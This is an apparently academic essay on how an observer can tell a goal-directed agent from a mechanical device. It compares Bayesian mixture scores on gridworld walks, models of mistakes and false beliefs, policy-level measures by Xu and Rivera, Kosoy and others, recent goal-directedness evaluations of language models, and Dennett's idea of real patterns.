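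Background knowledge can come from earlier cases. Suppose an observer has watched nine devices in the corridor, and all nine kept going. By Laplace's rule of succession, the tenth will do the same with probability 10/11. If the observer uses 10/11 as the weight of "keep going", the probability of "agent" after ten steps toward the balloon is 0.22. The observer has to settle the weight before the new trajectory begins, because otherwise they could tailor the prior to the trajectory as easily as they could tailor a goal to it.

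Armstrong and Mindermann think people rely on knowledge of this sort whenever they judge each other's motives. They describe a poker player, Alice, who holds a full house and calls. She may want Bob's money and call because her cards will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and call because his confidence suggests that he has the one hand that beats hers. Both explanations predict the call, and simplicity doesn't decide between them. Yet observers often agree in such cases, so Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about likely goals that they did not learn from observing behavior.

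Computational limits affect the agent class most. To predict anything from "it wants to win at Go", an observer has to work out which moves are good. A strong player can narrow the options to a few, while a beginner who knows only the rules can hardly rule out any. A speed prior doesn't reflect this difference, because it counts the time a device needs on the reference machine. A prior fitted to the observer would count the time the observer needs to derive a prediction, whether from a goal or from a rule. Under that prior, the short description of AlphaGo's policy network as wanting to win would be of little use to the beginner, however well it fits.

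## Mistakes and false beliefs in the agent hypothesis

Even an observer who knows a game well can find a weak player hard to predict. An average chess player is plainly trying to win but often misses the best move, and these mistakes follow patterns. Such a player might capture any undefended pawn, or see a threat one move ahead but not two.

The epsilon-greedy agents of Orseau and colleagues make mistakes with the same probability in every position and choose uniformly among the non-optimal actions. Suppose a chess position has 31 legal moves, one of them best, and the player finds it half the time. The epsilon-greedy formula gives each of the other 30 moves a probability of 1/60. If the player's mistakes always fall on one of three tempting moves, an observer who knew this could give each of the three a probability of 1/6. The two log-probabilities differ by 2.3 nats per mistake, or 46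 nats over a game with 20 mistakes.

The problem is worse against a strong opponent. If the goal is to win, the value of a move is the chance of winning after it. Against an opponent who never errs, that chance is zero for every move unless the position is already won. Every move is then optimal, so the goal of winning rules out none of them. Yet the player is still trying to win, perhaps with moves that would work against a weaker opponent.

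### A walk to a locked door

Some apparent mistakes are good choices given a false belief. Suppose a triangle stands at one end of a straight corridor, and the red balloon is six cells to its right. A locked door blocks the last step. The only other route goes up two cells, right six and down two, which takes ten steps. The triangle walks five steps to the door, finds it locked, walks back and takes the long way, reaching the balloon after 20 steps.

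On the true map, exactly one action is optimal at every step, and the five steps toward the door are mistakes. With four balloons as candidate goals, the epsilon-greedy score is

ln 4 + ln 21 + ln C(20, 5) + 5 ln 3 = 1.39 + 3.04 + 9.65 + 5.49 ≈ 19.6 nats.

The first two terms account for the choice of goal and the unknown error rate. The other two, about 15 nats, account for which moves were mistakes and which wrong action the triangle took each time. The formula treats five consecutive steps toward the same door as five separate mistakes.

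If the triangle starts facing the door and a locked door looks like a wall, the device mixture scores 17.7 nats. With the red balloon as the only goal counted, the comparison therefore favors a device by about 6 to 1, even though every move made sense given what the triangle knew.

Now suppose the observer can attribute beliefs as well as goals. The map has seven doors, all locked, and the observer considers eight equally likely beliefs: that every door is locked, or that one particular door is probably open. For a triangle that wants the red balloon and thinks this door is probably open, all 20 moves are optimal. The score is

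ln 4 + ln 8 + ln 21 = 1.39 + 2.08 + 3.04 ≈ 6.5 nats.

The belief costs 2 nats and saves 15, and the odds now favor an agent by about 76,000 to 1.

The triangle must not be certain that the door is open, because Bayes' rule can't revise a belief that gave the observed event probability zero. With a discount factor of 0.9, reaching the balloon is worth 0.59 through an open door, 0.39 by the long way, and 0.14 after a wasted trip to the door. Trying the door is therefore the better choice if the triangle thinks it is more than about 55% likely to be open.

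Orseau and colleagues' general definition has room for such agents, but every agent hypothesis in their experiments uses the true map.

### Errors that depend on their cost

Changing the error model can also improve the agent hypothesis. Under the e^(βV) rule that Baker and colleagues use, mistakes that lose a lot of value are rarer than mistakes that lose a little. This suits a chess player who often plays the second-best move but seldom gives away the queen.

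It doesn't help with the locked door. Bumping into a wall wastes one move, while a step toward the door wastes two, because the triangle has to come back. The triangle therefore made the most expensive mistake available five times in a row. If V is minus the number of moves still needed, the best-fitting β is 1.1, and the moves score 22.6 nats. With the best-fitting ε of 0.25, they score 16.7. (Neither figure includes a penalty for choosing the goal or the parameter.)

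Baker and colleagues' experiments on how people infer goals show what happens to β when a model lacks the right explanation. In the first, 16 people watched a dot move through a maze with three possible goals and a wall that sometimes had a gap. The animation paused partway, and the participants rated how likely each goal was. In the second, another 16 people saw a longer path and judged what the dot's goal had been at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people saw up to four complete paths and predicted which of two routes the dot would take from a new starting place.

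Baker and colleagues compared these judgments with three planning models and the simple heuristic that the goal is probably whatever the dot has just moved toward. The table shows each one's correlation with people's judgments.

| Model | Current goal | Earlier goal | Future route |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Goal can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Goal with a possible subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
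| Latest move only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

In the first experiment, the model with one fixed goal fitted best at β = 0.5, the model with changing goals at β = 2, and the model with subgoals at β = 2.5. A model that allows only one goal has to treat a purposeful detour as noise, so it needs a low β. But a low β also weakens every other inference, because an erratic planner's moves are poor evidence of what it wants. The same problem arises with epsilon at the locked door, where a single false belief looks like an error rate of 25%.

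The heuristic does almost as well as the best model in the first experiment, so the high correlations alone are weak evidence that people reason about plans. A few mazes provide better evidence. In these, the dot had gone around the wall instead of through the gap, which a dot heading for B would have used. Its latest moves fitted A and B equally well, but participants rated A nearly twice as likely. The heuristic ignores the earlier moves, so it rated the two goals about equal.

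### Inferring goals and beliefs together

In one maze, the dot goes around the wall and then turns toward B. Participants thought B unlikely at first and changed their minds after the turn, and the estimates from the model with changing goals shifted in the same way. But the dot may have wanted B all along without knowing about the gap in the wall. None of the models can represent this possibility, since they all assume that the dot knows the whole maze.

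To allow for it, an observer has to infer goals and beliefs jointly. If the two are independent beforehand,

P(goal, belief | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal, belief) × P(goal) × P(belief).

Baker and colleagues proposed this extension in 2009, but warned that optimal planning with incomplete knowledge is computationally intractable, so a model would have to approximate it. *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) presented a model that infers beliefs and desires together. The model in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) also infers what the actor perceives.

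Different combinations of goals and beliefs can explain the same behavior. The triangle may have gone to the locked door because it wanted to check the lock. The observer could consider eight equally likely plans instead of eight beliefs: going straight to the balloon, or visiting one of the seven doors first. The score would again be 6.5 nats, because the plan to visit the locked door first and the false belief lead to the same moves.

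A second walk from the same starting point would distinguish the two explanations. If the triangle had a false belief, it has since corrected it and will take the long way at once, but if it likes to check the lock, it will go to the door again. Similarly, participants in the third experiment became more confident that the dot had a subgoal when paths from different starting points passed through the same place.

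Both explanations are agent hypotheses and add to the agent mixture's likelihood, so the choice between agent and device doesn't depend on which one is right.

### Beliefs in a system's internal states

A system's internal workings, as well as its behavior, can be evidence of what it believes. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) assumes that the observer knows these workings. A POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process) is a decision problem in which the agent can't see the state of the world and has to infer it from clues. In the paper, the system is a machine whose internal state changes with each input and determines its output.

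To interpret the machine as an agent, the observer assigns each internal state a belief, which is a set of probabilities for the hidden states of the world. When an input changes the internal state, the new state's belief must follow from the old belief and the input by Bayes' rule. The output in each state must be the best action given that state's belief.

Biehl and Virgo give an example in which the internal state is a number between 0 and 1, interpreted as the probability that the world is in state 1 and not in state 2. The machine takes action 1 if the number is below 0.1188 and action 2 otherwise. Suppose the number is 0, so the machine takes action 1, and it then receives input 1. Its number changes to 0.25. In the attributed model, action 1 moves the world from state 2 to state 1 half the time, and input 1 has a probability of 1/5 in state 1 and 3/5 in state 2. Bayes' rule therefore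 gives

(1/2 × 1/5) / (1/2 × 1/5 + 1/2 × 3/5) = 1/4,

which matches the machine's new number.

The beliefs must be consistent but can be false. The triangle at the locked door can therefore qualify as an agent if one of its internal states represents "the door is probably open" and seeing the lock moves the triangle to a state that represents "the door is locked". Biehl and Virgo offer this consistency test as an alternative to comparing how well agent and device explanations predict behavior.

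The test requires exact updating and optimal choices, so a single mistake rules out an interpretation. Yet any deterministic machine can pass it under some interpretation. The observer imagines a hidden world whose state always equals the machine's own internal state, and a reward for whatever output the machine gives in that state. The machine's beliefs are then always right and its actions always optimal. The reward is another tailor-made goal, like those McGregor and colleagues construct from behavior alone. An observer would still need to compare the interpretation with a device description to find out whether it is useful.

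False beliefs about the world don't explain the average chess player's mistakes either. The player knows the rules and sees the whole board, which together determine the best move, but can't work it out. The framework of McGregor and colleagues can't represent this kind of failure. A person can believe that a jar holds seven biscuits without believing that the square of the number of biscuits is 49, but the framework can't tell these beliefs apart. McGregor and colleagues suspect that it would need significant additions to explain patterns of delay and error.

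Some models include limits on planning. Armstrong and Mindermann mention work that infers short-sighted planning together with a person's preferences, and other work in which players of economic games infer how far ahead their opponents plan. For the chess player, an observer might consider five equally likely search depths, which would lower the agent hypothesis's log marginal likelihood by at most 1.6 nats compared with using only the best-fitting depth.

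*On Agentic Behavioral Modeling* (Ostwald, Bruckner and colleagues, 2026) separates such limits from other errors. Its agent model describes how a person reaches a decision, including any uncertainty in perception. Its data model adds a chance that the observed action differs from the decision. Epsilon would fit best in the data model, where it would allow for whatever the agent model doesn't explain.

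### The price of a richer agent class

Each belief or limitation added to the agent class lets it fit more behavior, including the behavior of things that are not agents. Suppose the record of the walk to the locked door ends after ten moves, when the triangle is back where it started. A ball that rolls to the door and bounces back would make the same ten moves. If agents have to know the true map, the odds are about 340 to 1 in favor of a device, but with the eight possible beliefs they are 22 to 1 in favor of an agent. On the eleventh move the triangle turns up toward the long route, which a bouncing ball would not do.

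The mixture penalizes a longer list of beliefs only weakly. Over the full 20 moves, the observer could include about 600,000 equally likely beliefs before the device explanation did equally well. Bayes' rule provides a stronger safeguard because it requires each belief to follow from the last. If the triangle could adopt a new belief before every move, the observer could justify any path with some sequence of beliefs. With one belief for each of the four directions, choosing among them would carry a penalty of 1.39 nats per move, and the agent explanation would do no better than picking directions uniformly at random.

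Ostwald and colleagues check their models by simulating data from a known model and testing whether the analysis recovers it. A similar check here would generate paths from balls and simple rules, and count how often the comparison favors an agent class with false beliefs.

### When any planner is allowed

In the extreme case, an agent may plan in any way. Armstrong and Mindermann study this case as the problem of splitting a known policy π into a planner p and a reward function R with p(R) = π. Every reward function belongs to such a pair, because one possible planner returns π whatever the reward is. So without assumptions about the planner, the policy gives no information about the reward, and watching the agent for longer doesn't help.

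Preferring simple planner-reward pairs doesn't solve the problem, because a planner that ignores its reward is always among the simplest. Any pair that fits the behavior already produces the policy, so a little more code is enough to make a planner that outputs that policy whatever the reward. Reversing the sign of both the planner and the reward also leaves the policy unchanged, and the new description is almost the same length. For example, a triangle that heads for a balloon may want to reach it and plan well, or want to avoid it and always choose the worst action for doing so.

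Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that the pair most people would consider reasonable is more complex than these degenerate ones. They support this with examples. In one study, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of such a bias would have to specify its size and explain why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, and sometimes change their minds.

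This result doesn't apply to Orseau and colleagues' comparison as they define it, because they fix the planner: every agent aims for the optimal action and errs at random. A planner that ignores its reward counts as a device, not an agent. Only agents with ε near 1 resemble the reversed planner, and only slightly. If such an agent's goal is the red balloon, it almost never takes a best step toward it.

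Armstrong and Mindermann also have a different aim, to find out which reward a person has. The agent mixture adds up the likelihoods of all goals, so an observer can be confident that a system is an agent without knowing what it wants, or even whether it wants to reach the balloon or avoid it.

The problem returns if the observer tries to explain patterned mistakes by admitting every computable planner. The agent class then contains a copy of each device, in the form of a planner that ignores its goal. If the copy takes k extra bits to describe, then

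M_g(y | x) ≥ 2^(−k) × M_d(y | x),

and the odds for a device can never exceed 2^k to 1. Tailor-made goals led to a similar limit, but only for deterministic devices. This one covers random devices too, since a planner that ignores its goal can return any policy.

A simplicity prior can't remove these copies, so the observer has to exclude them by restricting which planners the agent hypothesis allows. The observer could require that a different goal would have led to different behavior, or allow only particular failings, such as a short search or a false belief that the agent corrects when it sees the evidence. The observer can't justify such a restriction from the recorded moves, because the excluded planners fit them equally well, and so has to decide beforehand which kinds of failure are compatible with having a goal.

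## Scoring whole policies instead of single trajectories

A trajectory only records what a system did in the situations it encountered. If nobody moves them, a lectern and a machine that would wheel itself back into place have the same trajectory. An observer who knows the system's whole policy also knows what it would do if someone moved it. Learning the whole policy is often feasible for a computer program, because the observer can put the program in any state and see what it does.

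Knowing the policy isn't enough to tell an agent from a device, because every deterministic policy is optimal for some reward function. Xu and Rivera therefore ask how many reward functions make the policy optimal, and compare that with how often the policy would turn up by chance.

### Two ways to draw a policy

Their setting is a Markov decision process, a world of states and actions like the gridworlds, but without a reward function of its own. One way to draw a policy is to pick an action at random for every state. The other is to give every transition an independent random reward between −1 and 1 and then solve for the optimal policy. The score of a policy π is the ratio

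G(π) = P(π | random rewards, solved) / P(π | random actions).

The score is a Bayes factor with the policy as the data. A score of 3 means that solving a random reward function produces the policy three times as often as picking actions at random does. Random actions make all policies equally probable, so the scores of all policies average exactly 1, and some can be above 1 only if others are below it.

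Xu and Rivera note that the numerator corresponds to Orseau and colleagues' agent mixture with equal weights for all reward functions, and the denominator to their device mixture. To allow for mistakes, the observer can also draw an error rate and then a policy that is only nearly optimal.

### A world with two states

Suppose there are two states, A and B, and two actions, "stay" and "move". This gives four policies: go to A and stay there, go to B and stay there, alternate between the two, or stay wherever you are. Choosing an action uniformly at random for each state produces each policy with probability 1/4.

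For the numerator, we can take the four rewards to be uniform between 0 and 1. Using −1 to 1 gives the same result, because shifting and stretching all rewards together doesn't change which policy is best. With a discount factor near 1, only the long-run average reward per step matters. Staying in A earns a per step, staying in B earns b, and alternating earns c, the average of the rewards for the two moves. The optimal policy ends up repeating whichever of these three behaviors earns the most per step.

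Alternating is best if a and b are both below c, which has probability c² for a given c. The mean of c is 1/2 and its variance is 1/24, so the average of c² is 1/4 + 1/24 = 7/24. By symmetry, the two policies that settle in one state share the remaining 17/24, or 17/48 each. Staying wherever you are is optimal only if A and B are equally good, which has probability zero. Dividing each probability by 1/4 gives scores of 17/12 for each policy that settles in one state, 7/6 for alternating and 0 for staying wherever you are.

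The lectern follows the last of these policies. If it starts in A, it produces the same trajectory as a system that would return to A from B. An observer who sees only the trajectory has to average over the two policies, which gives a score of 17/24, or slight evidence against a goal. Scoring the whole policy separates them completely, giving 17/12 for the system that returns to A and 0 for the lectern.

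The scores depend on the discount factor. With a factor of 0, only the next reward counts, so each action is equally likely to be the better one in each state, and all four policies score exactly 1. With a factor of 0.99, staying wherever you are scores about 0.01. The scores also depend on whether rewards belong to transitions or states. If they belong to states, alternating earns the average of the two states' rewards and can never beat staying in the better one, so the scores become 2, 2, 0 and 0. The circling triangle had the same problem when its goals could depend only on position.

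The denominator is a poor substitute for a device class, as Xu and Rivera partly concede when they call the original device mixture more elegant. It gives every table of actions the same probability, however simple the rule behind it. "Always move" is a very simple rule, yet it scores 7/6. Suppose the observer gives half the device prior to the two rules that ignore the state, "always move" and "always stay", and spreads the other half over all four policies. The device class then produces "always move" with probability 3/8, and the policy's score falls to 7/9. A high score under the original ratio shows that a goal explains the policy better than chance, but not whether a simple rule would explain it better than the goal does.

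### Sparse rewards

Xu and Rivera prefer to count simple reward functions, and one with a separate value for every transition is complicated, so they use sparsity as a stand-in for simplicity. The observer draws a number k between 1 and the number of transitions, then gives random rewards to k transitions and zero or nearly zero to the rest. They hope such rewards favor farsighted policies, which cross many unrewarded states to reach a rewarded one.

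A third ratio divides the probability of a policy under sparse rewards by its probability under dense ones. It is meant to measure how simple a policy's goals are, given that the policy fits some goal. The table gives all three ratios for the two-state world, with ties between optimal policies split evenly.

| Policy | Dense over random | Sparse over random | Sparse over dense |
|---|---|---|---|
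| Go to A and stay | 1.42 | 1.27 | 0.89 |
| Go to B and stay | 1.42 | 1.27 | 0.89 |
| Alternate | 1.17 | 1.30 | 1.12 |
| Stay wherever you are | 0 | 0.17 | no upper limit |

By the third ratio, the lectern's policy is the most goal-directed of all, because a sparse reward can be negative. If the only reward is a penalty for moving from A to B, staying put is optimal, but so is going to A and staying there. With one reward (k = 1), it falls on one of the two moves half the time, it is negative half the time, and the tie goes to staying put half the time, for a probability of 1/8. With k = 2, both moves carry penalties with probability 1/24. With more rewards, staying put is never optimal, so the average over the four values of k is 1/24. This is small, but under dense rewards the policy's probability shrinks to zero as the discount factor approaches 1.

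Such a small world may exaggerate the effect. But in a larger one, a few penalties and no attractive destination would still leave many policies tied, including aimless ones. Restricting the sparse rewards to positive values would remove this particular problem.

### Estimating the ratio with a classifier

A process with ten states and four actions has 4¹⁰ policies, about a million. To estimate the numerator for one of them directly, the observer would have to keep drawing and solving reward functions until that policy had turned up several times. Xu and Rivera avoid this by training a classifier. They generate equal numbers of policies by the two methods and train the classifier to tell which method produced a given policy. If it gives a probability q to "random rewards", Bayes' rule says that the score is

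G(π) = q / (1 − q).

With equal priors, q corresponds to Orseau and colleagues' posterior probability of "agent". For the policy that goes to A and stays there, a perfect classifier would output 17/29, or about 59%.

Even a perfect classifier would be right only 62.5% of the time in the two-state world, because random actions often produce the same policies as random rewards. It would label the policy of always staying in the current state "random actions" and every other policy "random rewards". Low accuracy may therefore mean that the two methods produce similar policies, rather than that the classifier is bad.

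The classifier may also receive only a summary of the policy, such as the number of states in which it stays put. Then the ratio applies to the summary, and all policies with the same summary get the same score, which mattered in the experiments.

### Ten thousand small worlds

For their first experiment, Xu and Rivera generated 10,000 random decision processes with ten states, four actions and a discount factor of 0.9. Every action had a fixed result, and every state had at least one self-loop, an action that led back to the same state. They put random rewards on a random number of transitions, then solved half of the processes and chose policies at random for the other half. They trained two kinds of classifier, a logistic regression and a small neural network, without giving them the rewards as input.

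The most predictive feature was the number of self-loops in the policy, followed by the number of states directly reachable from those the policy visits, and then the number of steps before the policy starts repeating itself. Policies obtained by solving reward functions had fewer self-loops and more directly reachable states. Combining features raised accuracy by only 1 to 4 percentage points, and the neural network did no better than the regression.

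Xu and Rivera connect this pattern with work by Turner and colleagues, who found that optimal policies tend to keep options open, which they call power-seeking. The two-state world suggests a simpler explanation for the self-loops. Staying put in several states makes sense only if each is the best place to be, which is seldom true of more than one or two states when the goal is farsighted. A random policy in these worlds stays put in at least two and a half of the ten states on average. The classifier can therefore do well by counting self-loops, and it will classify a policy that never stays put as goal-directed.

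Two further results limit how widely the ratio applies. First, the classifiers failed to separate sparse from dense rewards in these worlds. Second, when each action led to random states with random probabilities, the policies showed almost no sign of goals. Xu and Rivera drew 10,000 reward functions for such a process, and the most frequent optimal policy came up one to three times. Picking 10,000 policies at random from a million would give about the same result. If the world has no structure for a plan to exploit, nearly all policies may be about equally likely to be optimal, and all scores are then close to 1.

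### The taxi

The second experiment used Taxi, a standard test environment in which a taxi must pick up a passenger and deliver them to the right place. It has 500 states and six actions, too many for Xu and Rivera to sample optimal policies exactly, so they trained policies by trial and error. They trained fifty on dense random rewards and fifty on rewards in which 99% of the states were worth almost nothing. They then trained an ensemble of 40 neural networks to tell such groups apart. Its test loss was below 0.2, compared with 0.69 for guessing.

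Xu and Rivera also tested the classifiers on other kinds of policies. Policies trained on the game's real reward looked clearly different from random ones, as expected. Policies that used a search algorithm to plan ahead received similar ratings to the trained ones, but with less confidence. Xu and Rivera then altered trained taxi policies by tossing a coin, in each state where the taxi stayed put, to decide whether to make it move instead. Less reassuringly, the altered policies looked *more* goal-directed than the originals.

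Xu and Rivera also changed 70 to 80 actions at random in each trained policy, so that the taxi got stuck in loops and no longer pursued anything consistently, but the ratings hardly changed. The ratings also stayed the same when they swapped the actions in pairs, so that the taxi drove north wherever it had driven south and east wherever it had driven west, but stayed put in the same places. They take this as strong evidence that the classifiers were responding to something like how often the taxi stays put.

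The classifier that separates sparse from dense rewards rated the trained taxis as dense, although the game gives its main reward only for the delivery. Xu and Rivera suggest this happened because a taxi can earn the delivery reward only once, while the policies in the training set could return to a rewarded state repeatedly. They call the whole set of tests inconclusive, but the results with scrambled and reversed taxis seem to count against the claim that the classifiers recognize goals.

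### Sparse and dense training of a language model

The third experiment examined the internals of a language model, Meta's LLaMA-2-7B (2023), instead of policies. Xu and Rivera fine-tuned copies of it on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. They trained some copies on every token (a word or piece of a word) in each solution, which they call a dense loss, and others on only one or ten random tokens per solution, a sparse loss. They then trained a classifier to distinguish the copies by their activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes a text.

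The classifier also worked on copies trained on a different set of mathematics problems. It ranked the models trained on one token as the sparsest, then those trained on ten tokens, then those trained on all of them, even when its own training had left out one of these conditions. Xu and Rivera report an accuracy above 70% for the dense loss. The classifier also labeled a model trained by direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, as sparse with about 66% accuracy.

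The classifier has evidently detected a real effect of the training, but it is unclear whether that effect has anything to do with goals. In a decision process, sparse and dense rewards are different goals with different optimal policies. Here, both losses reward predicting the correct next token. The sparse loss equals the dense loss when averaged over the random choice of token, so both push the model in the same direction on average, though the sparse loss provides less information per text. The classifier may simply be detecting how much each copy learned, or how noisy its training signal was.

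Training a language model on fixed text also gives no advantage to farsighted policies, because the model's prediction at one position doesn't change the text at the next. This resembles the two-state world with a discount factor of 0, where the score was equally bad at distinguishing all policies. In the taxi's world, by contrast, a rare reward favors policies that make many unrewarded moves to reach it. Training by trial and error, with a reward only at the end of a long task, would match the theory more closely.

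Xu and Rivera call the results preliminary and warn that the classifier may have adapted to their fine-tuning procedure. They have no independent way to establish which models are goal-directed, and Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that anyone could find one.

### Work since 2024

All of these results date from 2024, and later experiments on language models have mostly asked a different question. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, object that earlier measures, including those of Orseau and colleagues and of Xu and Rivera, don't separate having a goal from being good at reaching it. They give a model a goal and measure how much of its ability it uses:

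(actual performance − random performance) / (performance at full ability − random performance).

In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, after measuring the blocks with an imprecise instrument. Two random blocks make a tower of 15 cm on average. If a model can measure well enough to reach 17 cm but builds towers of 16 cm, it scores 0.5, because it achieves half the possible gain over random choice. Everitt and colleagues estimate the height a model could reach by testing each skill separately. Most of the models they tested in spring 2025 scored below 1, often because they took too few measurements.

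In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) returned to gridworlds, with the language model GPT-OSS-20B choosing the moves. Rotating or mirroring the grid made no significant difference to the model's performance, so it wasn't relying on a habit such as going right. The model always fetched a key that opened a door on the way to the goal, but when there was no door and the key was useless, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves were toward it. An observer who scored only the stated goal would count these moves as random errors, but including the key among the candidate goals might reveal a second, weaker goal.

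Arghal and colleagues also trained classifiers on the model's activations to decode the model's representation of its own location and the goal's. They recovered a rough map, and the model's moves were mostly consistent with it. This test is more specific than the contrast between sparse and dense losses because it looks for parts of an agent explanation, such as beliefs about the surroundings and planned moves. But in both of these later experiments, the researchers gave the model a goal and measured how well it pursued it. They didn't compare the agent explanation with a rule.

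### A goal against chance

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) also leaves out the device class. It defines maximum-entropy goal-directedness as how much better a goal predicts a system's choices than a uniform guess does. To get the goal's predictions, the paper takes the most random policy that achieves each possible level of success, then uses whichever of these policies predicts the system best. For example, if a mouse can go left or right and goes toward the cheese 80% of the time, the best policy predicts its choice with an average log-probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin toss, so the mouse scores 0.19 nats. If it always went toward the cheese, it would score 0.69. When the goal isn't known, the measure uses the best one in a class of candidates. In a small gridworld with a cliff, the score fell as MacDermott and colleagues made the policy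 more random. It also fell when they enlarged the target area, since reaching an easy target is weaker evidence of trying. The measure doesn't require choosing which devices to include, but it can't distinguish a goal from a rule that makes the same predictions. A ball that rolls ten steps down the corridor toward a balloon gets the highest possible score, 13.9 nats. And if goals can be about the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the highest score.

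### Kosoy's measure

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on the theory of AI alignment, replaces chance with a much stronger rival. The measure appears in Kosoy (2023), *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda: Status 2023*, and it compares the length of a goal with the length of the shortest policy that serves the goal equally well:

g(π) = max over (U, M) of [ min K(π′) − K(U, M) ].

K is description complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces something. U is a utility function, and M is a reference machine whose Solomonoff prior is the system's model of the world. The minimum is over every policy π′ that achieves at least as much expected utility as π, and the maximum is over utility functions and world models, so the pair that makes the system look most like an agent sets the score.

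Suppose a goal and world model take 3,000 bits to describe, and no policy shorter than 50,000 bits would do as well as the system does. The system then scores at least 47,000 bits, the difference between the two lengths. If a goal tailor-made to copy a rule takes 510 bits and the rule itself takes 500, the difference is −10 bits, so the goal contributes nothing. The lectern can't score highly either, because the policy it already follows is one of the candidates for the shortest policy and takes only a few bits to describe. Kosoy interprets the measure as roughly the number of bits in a policy's description that contribute to its agency.

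Unlike a mixture's likelihood, the measure doesn't require the goal to predict every action. A chess player may have many odd habits that make no difference to winning. They make the policy longer, but a policy without them would win as often, so they don't affect the score. The measure also distinguishes agency from complexity. Tossing a coin for every action would almost certainly produce a very long policy, but Kosoy conjectures that it would very rarely produce one with a high score.

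Changing the reference machine shifts the score by at most a constant, so small scores are meaningless, but a score of 47,000 bits hardly changes. AIXI, the uncomputable ideal agent, has an infinite score because no program performs as well.

A reader's comment on Kosoy's article raises a problem with short programs. A general planning algorithm takes little code, and so does an instruction to run it for an astronomically long time. Combined with a goal, they make a short policy that may pursue it extremely well. The minimum is then only slightly longer than the goal, so a very powerful optimizer gets a low score. This is another form of the interpreter argument, and the planner's length again limits the score.

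Kosoy agrees and calls this version a toy model. A realistic one would also penalize computation. In an earlier proposal, Kosoy added up the length of a program, the memory it needs and the logarithm of its running time, each multiplied by a weight. Because of the logarithm, searching for an answer adds about as much to the total as storing it. If each doubling of the running time adds one bit, as under the speed prior, a brute-force search for 30 moves on the grid adds 60 bits, the same as writing the moves out. The short planner is therefore penalized for its search, and a system that finds good moves with much less computation can score higher than before. How much higher depends on the weights, which Kosoy does not specify.

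## Whether the verdict describes the system or the observer

Kosoy's score depends on weights someone has to choose, and Orseau and colleagues' posterior depends on a list of goals and a class of devices. When their formula gives "agent" a probability of 0.87, it is not obvious which claim has that probability.

### Two hypotheses or two codes

Taken literally, 0.87 is the probability that an agent rather than a device produced the moves. The overall mixture suggests this reading, because Orseau and colleagues assume that one of the two classes explains the trajectory "and nothing else". But an observer can divide probability this way only between mutually exclusive alternatives, and McGregor and colleagues insist that a goal and a mechanism are two descriptions of one system. Suppose the observer opens up the triangle and finds a program that compares routes to the red balloon and picks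 the shortest. The program maps inputs to outputs, which makes the triangle a device, and pursues a goal, which makes it an agent, so both descriptions are certain and their probabilities add up to 2 instead of 1.

The literal reading also fits the gridworld experiments badly. A person chose the moves on every path except the random one. If the question were what produced the moves, "agent" would arguably be the right answer even for the triangle that ran in circles.

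The number makes more sense as a comparison of two codes. In information theory, a sender who expects a message with probability p can encode it in about −log₂ p bits. Ten steps toward the balloon in the corridor take 5.5 bits in a code based on the agent mixture, 8.2 bits in one based on the device mixture, and 20 bits if the sender spells out each move. The agent code is 2.7 bits shorter, and 2 to the power of 2.7 is 6.5, the same odds for "agent" that the formula gave. Both codes reproduce the same moves, so neither has to be false. The even prior corresponds to the one bit needed to specify to the receiver which code follows. Orseau and colleagues allow this reading when they remark that the negative logarithms of the posteriors can be interpreted as complexities or relative losses.

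An observer also uses the posterior to predict the next move. After ten steps, the probability of another step to the right is 92% under the agent code and 79% under the device code. Weighting these by 0.87 and 0.13 gives an overall prediction of 90%. The posterior therefore describes how much the observer should rely on each code, based on the moves so far, and the observer can use it without believing that the triangle is only one kind of thing.

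An observer who assigns the agent explanation a posterior of 0.87 for each of a hundred systems can't conclude that 87 of them are agents. That conclusion would follow if the corridor contained only mice and balls, in equal numbers, and if mice moved as the agent mixture predicts and balls as the device mixture predicts. The two explanations would then exclude each other, and about 87 in 100 such trajectories would belong to mice.

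### Patterns that nobody has to notice

Dennett (1991) also uses code lengths to defend the view that beliefs and desires are more than a manner of speaking. *Real Patterns* shows six pictures of 900 dots each, all made by a program that prints five black squares in a row and adds a varying amount of random noise. Sending the color of every dot in a picture takes 900 bits. The picture can also be sent as "black squares, with the following exceptions". If a quarter of the dots have the wrong color, the list of exceptions takes about 730 bits, so this method is still shorter. If half of them do, the exceptions alone take 900 bits and the squares are gone. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, even if nobody ever finds that description.

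Observers differ in which patterns they notice. Chess experts can recall a position from a real game after a glance, but they do much worse when the same pieces are placed at random. The same 900 dots would look like noise to almost anyone if they were written out as a string of digits. Dennett calls his view mild realism. It lies between the view of Jerry Fodor, who expects to find beliefs as structures in the brain, and that of Richard Rorty, who holds that the pattern exists only for the observer.

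On the grid, the equivalent of the dot-by-dot list records each move in two bits. The detour to the blue balloon takes 132 bits this way, 121 bits using the device explanations and 104 using the agent explanations. Both kinds of explanation are shorter than the list, so by Dennett's test the detour contains two real patterns, a habit and a goal. The circles take 50 bits move by move, 26 using the device explanations and 54 using the agent explanations, so they contain a habit but no pursuit of a balloon. The posterior doesn't show this difference, because it is close to 0 or 1 in both cases.

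Dennett also rules out naming the six pictures A to F and transmitting a single letter. The names have to belong to a system that can name every possible picture of 900 dots, and in such a system a name can take as many bits as the dots themselves. The goal of circling is like one of those single letters, because it was added to the list only after the triangle had circled. A pattern can exist whether or not anyone sees it, but observers who want to show that it exists have to choose their language before they look at the data.

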